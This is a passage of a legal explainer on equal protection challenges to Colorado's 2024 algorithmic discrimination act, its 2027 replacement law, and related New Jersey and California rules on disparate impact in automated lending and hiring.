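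The exception is still hard to defend. Suppose a company's software invited only Black students to apply for an internship, in order to increase diversity. The attorney general could not have treated this as algorithmic discrimination, but he could have if the software had invited only white students for some other purpose. Excusing discrimination because it serves diversity gives some people less protection than others, and a state has few ways to justify that after the Harvard ruling. A court could probably have struck down the exception alone and kept the duty of care, which would then have protected everyone equally.

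The Justice Department's broader claim would remain. It depends on a prediction about how companies would respond, and there is no evidence either way because the act was never enforced. The act's text gives the prediction some support. It required companies to check every year that their systems were not discriminating, and xAI puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation. It is often hard to know in advance whether a disparity is unlawful, so a cautious company might have tried to eliminate it. But a company could earn the presumption of reasonable care through assessments and documentation, even if its selection rates were unequal.

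xAI is not a rejected applicant, but that should not prevent it from raising such a claim. In *Monterey Mechanical v. Wilson* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a business can challenge a government requirement to discriminate against others.

### Measuring, replacing and equalizing

In its argument, the Justice Department conflates requirements that interfere with a company's decisions to different degrees. A state could require lenders to measure their models' racial effects, to search for a less discriminatory model and adopt it, or to reach a specified racial outcome.

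A requirement to measure racial effects does not change the outcome of anyone's application. If the Equal Protection Clause restricts only racial classifications and neutral rules adopted to hold a group back, the requirement is lawful for the same reason that the census may ask about race. If the Clause also prohibits neutral acts meant to change racial results, a requirement only to measure should still be lawful, because it does not require anyone to change those results.

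A requirement to measure outcomes by race can draw strict scrutiny if it comes with a threat of investigation. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a rule of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations. Under one of the rule's two options, stations reported the race and sex of their job applicants, and the agency had said it would investigate stations that attracted few women or minorities. The court held that this pressured stations to recruit by race, applied strict scrutiny and struck the rule down. A state that wants lenders to measure racial effects should therefore avoid investigating them just because their numbers are low.

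The two readings differ most over an order to adopt a less discriminatory model. Such an order can protect whichever group a model disadvantages, and every applicant still faces one race-blind standard. On the narrow reading, the state would need only a rational reason for the order, such as removing barriers that serve no business purpose. On the broad reading, the state is making a private lender choose a model by its racial results, to the detriment of the white applicants whom only Model A would approve. The order would then face strict scrutiny and probably fail, unless the state could tie it to specific past discrimination.

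A legislature could reduce this risk by leaving race out of the command. It might require lenders to choose, among equally accurate models, the one that refuses the fewest people who would repay. Model A refuses 110 such people and Model B refuses 100, so the lender would have to use Model B. This rule would not always favor the model with the smaller racial gap, which helps show that it has a purpose other than narrowing that gap. Opponents could still search the legislative record for a racial motive, as parents did in the Fairfax school case.

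A legal requirement to reach a set result is the hardest kind to defend. Suppose a state required the approval rate for Black applicants to be at least 90% of the rate for white applicants. Upstart's monitor used that figure to decide when to look for alternatives, but here lenders would have to meet it. In the earlier example, a lender with a perfect model would have a ratio of about 0.86 and would break the law. To comply, it could lend to six Black applicants who would default, or refuse 27 white applicants who would repay.

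Even on the narrow reading, such a law would probably be unconstitutional, because the state itself would be setting outcomes by race. *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), an earlier case from the same Washington court, supports this conclusion. When the FCC reviewed stations' licenses, it compared the racial makeup of their staff with that of the local workforce. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the agency had imposed no quota, because the comparison gave stations a reason to hire by race.

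Colorado's 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination and reduce the risk of it, but did not require a particular result. The Justice Department's case is strongest if courts accept the broad reading. On the narrow reading, the department would have to show that the duty of care worked as a hidden target, and the two broadcasting cases would be its best authority.

### The replacement law

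The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The 2024 text remains law until then, although the April order prevents Weiser from enforcing it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general among the duties the legislature removed. The bill also removes the general duty of reasonable care and the definition of algorithmic discrimination, including its exceptions.

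The new law mainly requires disclosure. A company must notify people when it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and tell the person how to request more information, correct errors and seek human review. The company does not have to measure racial effects or look for a better model.

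Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The new law does not settle how far those laws cover unintended disparities.

The law may still make model choice easier to challenge. A rejected applicant can ask for the model's name and version number, and companies must keep compliance records for three years. Those records may include logs of changes to the model and documentation of "material mitigation changes". A white applicant's lawyer could seek them to show why a lender switched from Model A to Model B, and a Black applicant's lawyer could seek them from a lender that had considered the switch and decided against it.

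The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed proposed rules on August 11, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. Once the rules are final, xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the new law. It could adapt its free speech claims to the disclosure duties, but the two main provisions its equal protection claim challenged, the diversity exception and the duty to prevent disparate impact, are gone. The court may therefore never decide whether the 2024 act was constitutional.

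### New Jersey and California

Other states still regulate unequal effects directly. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers credit, employment and housing. Claims proceed much as they do under federal law, and the company must show that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The rules apply to automated tools, so a New Jersey lender that keeps Model A risks liability under state law even though federal regulators no longer recognize such claims for credit.

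California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They do not require employers to test for bias, but they make testing relevant when someone sues. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what the results were, and how the employer responded to them. An employer that never tested, or that found a large gap and ignored it, is in a weaker position.

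| Law | Measuring racial effects | Adopting a less discriminatory model | Set racial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Required in practice by the yearly assessments | Not mentioned, but reasonable care might require it | None |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Not required | Only if existing discrimination law requires it | None |
| New Jersey | Not expressly required | Keeping the old model can lead to liability | None |
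| California (employment) | Not required, but testing counts as evidence | Keeping the old model can lead to liability | None |

If courts accepted the Justice Department's argument against Colorado's 2024 act, New Jersey's rules would be more vulnerable than that act was, because they impose liability for disparate impact directly and both the state and private plaintiffs can sue. California's employment law has the same weakness, but its testing provision is easier to defend on its own because an employer that tests its model and can justify the disparity it finds does not have to change anyone's result.
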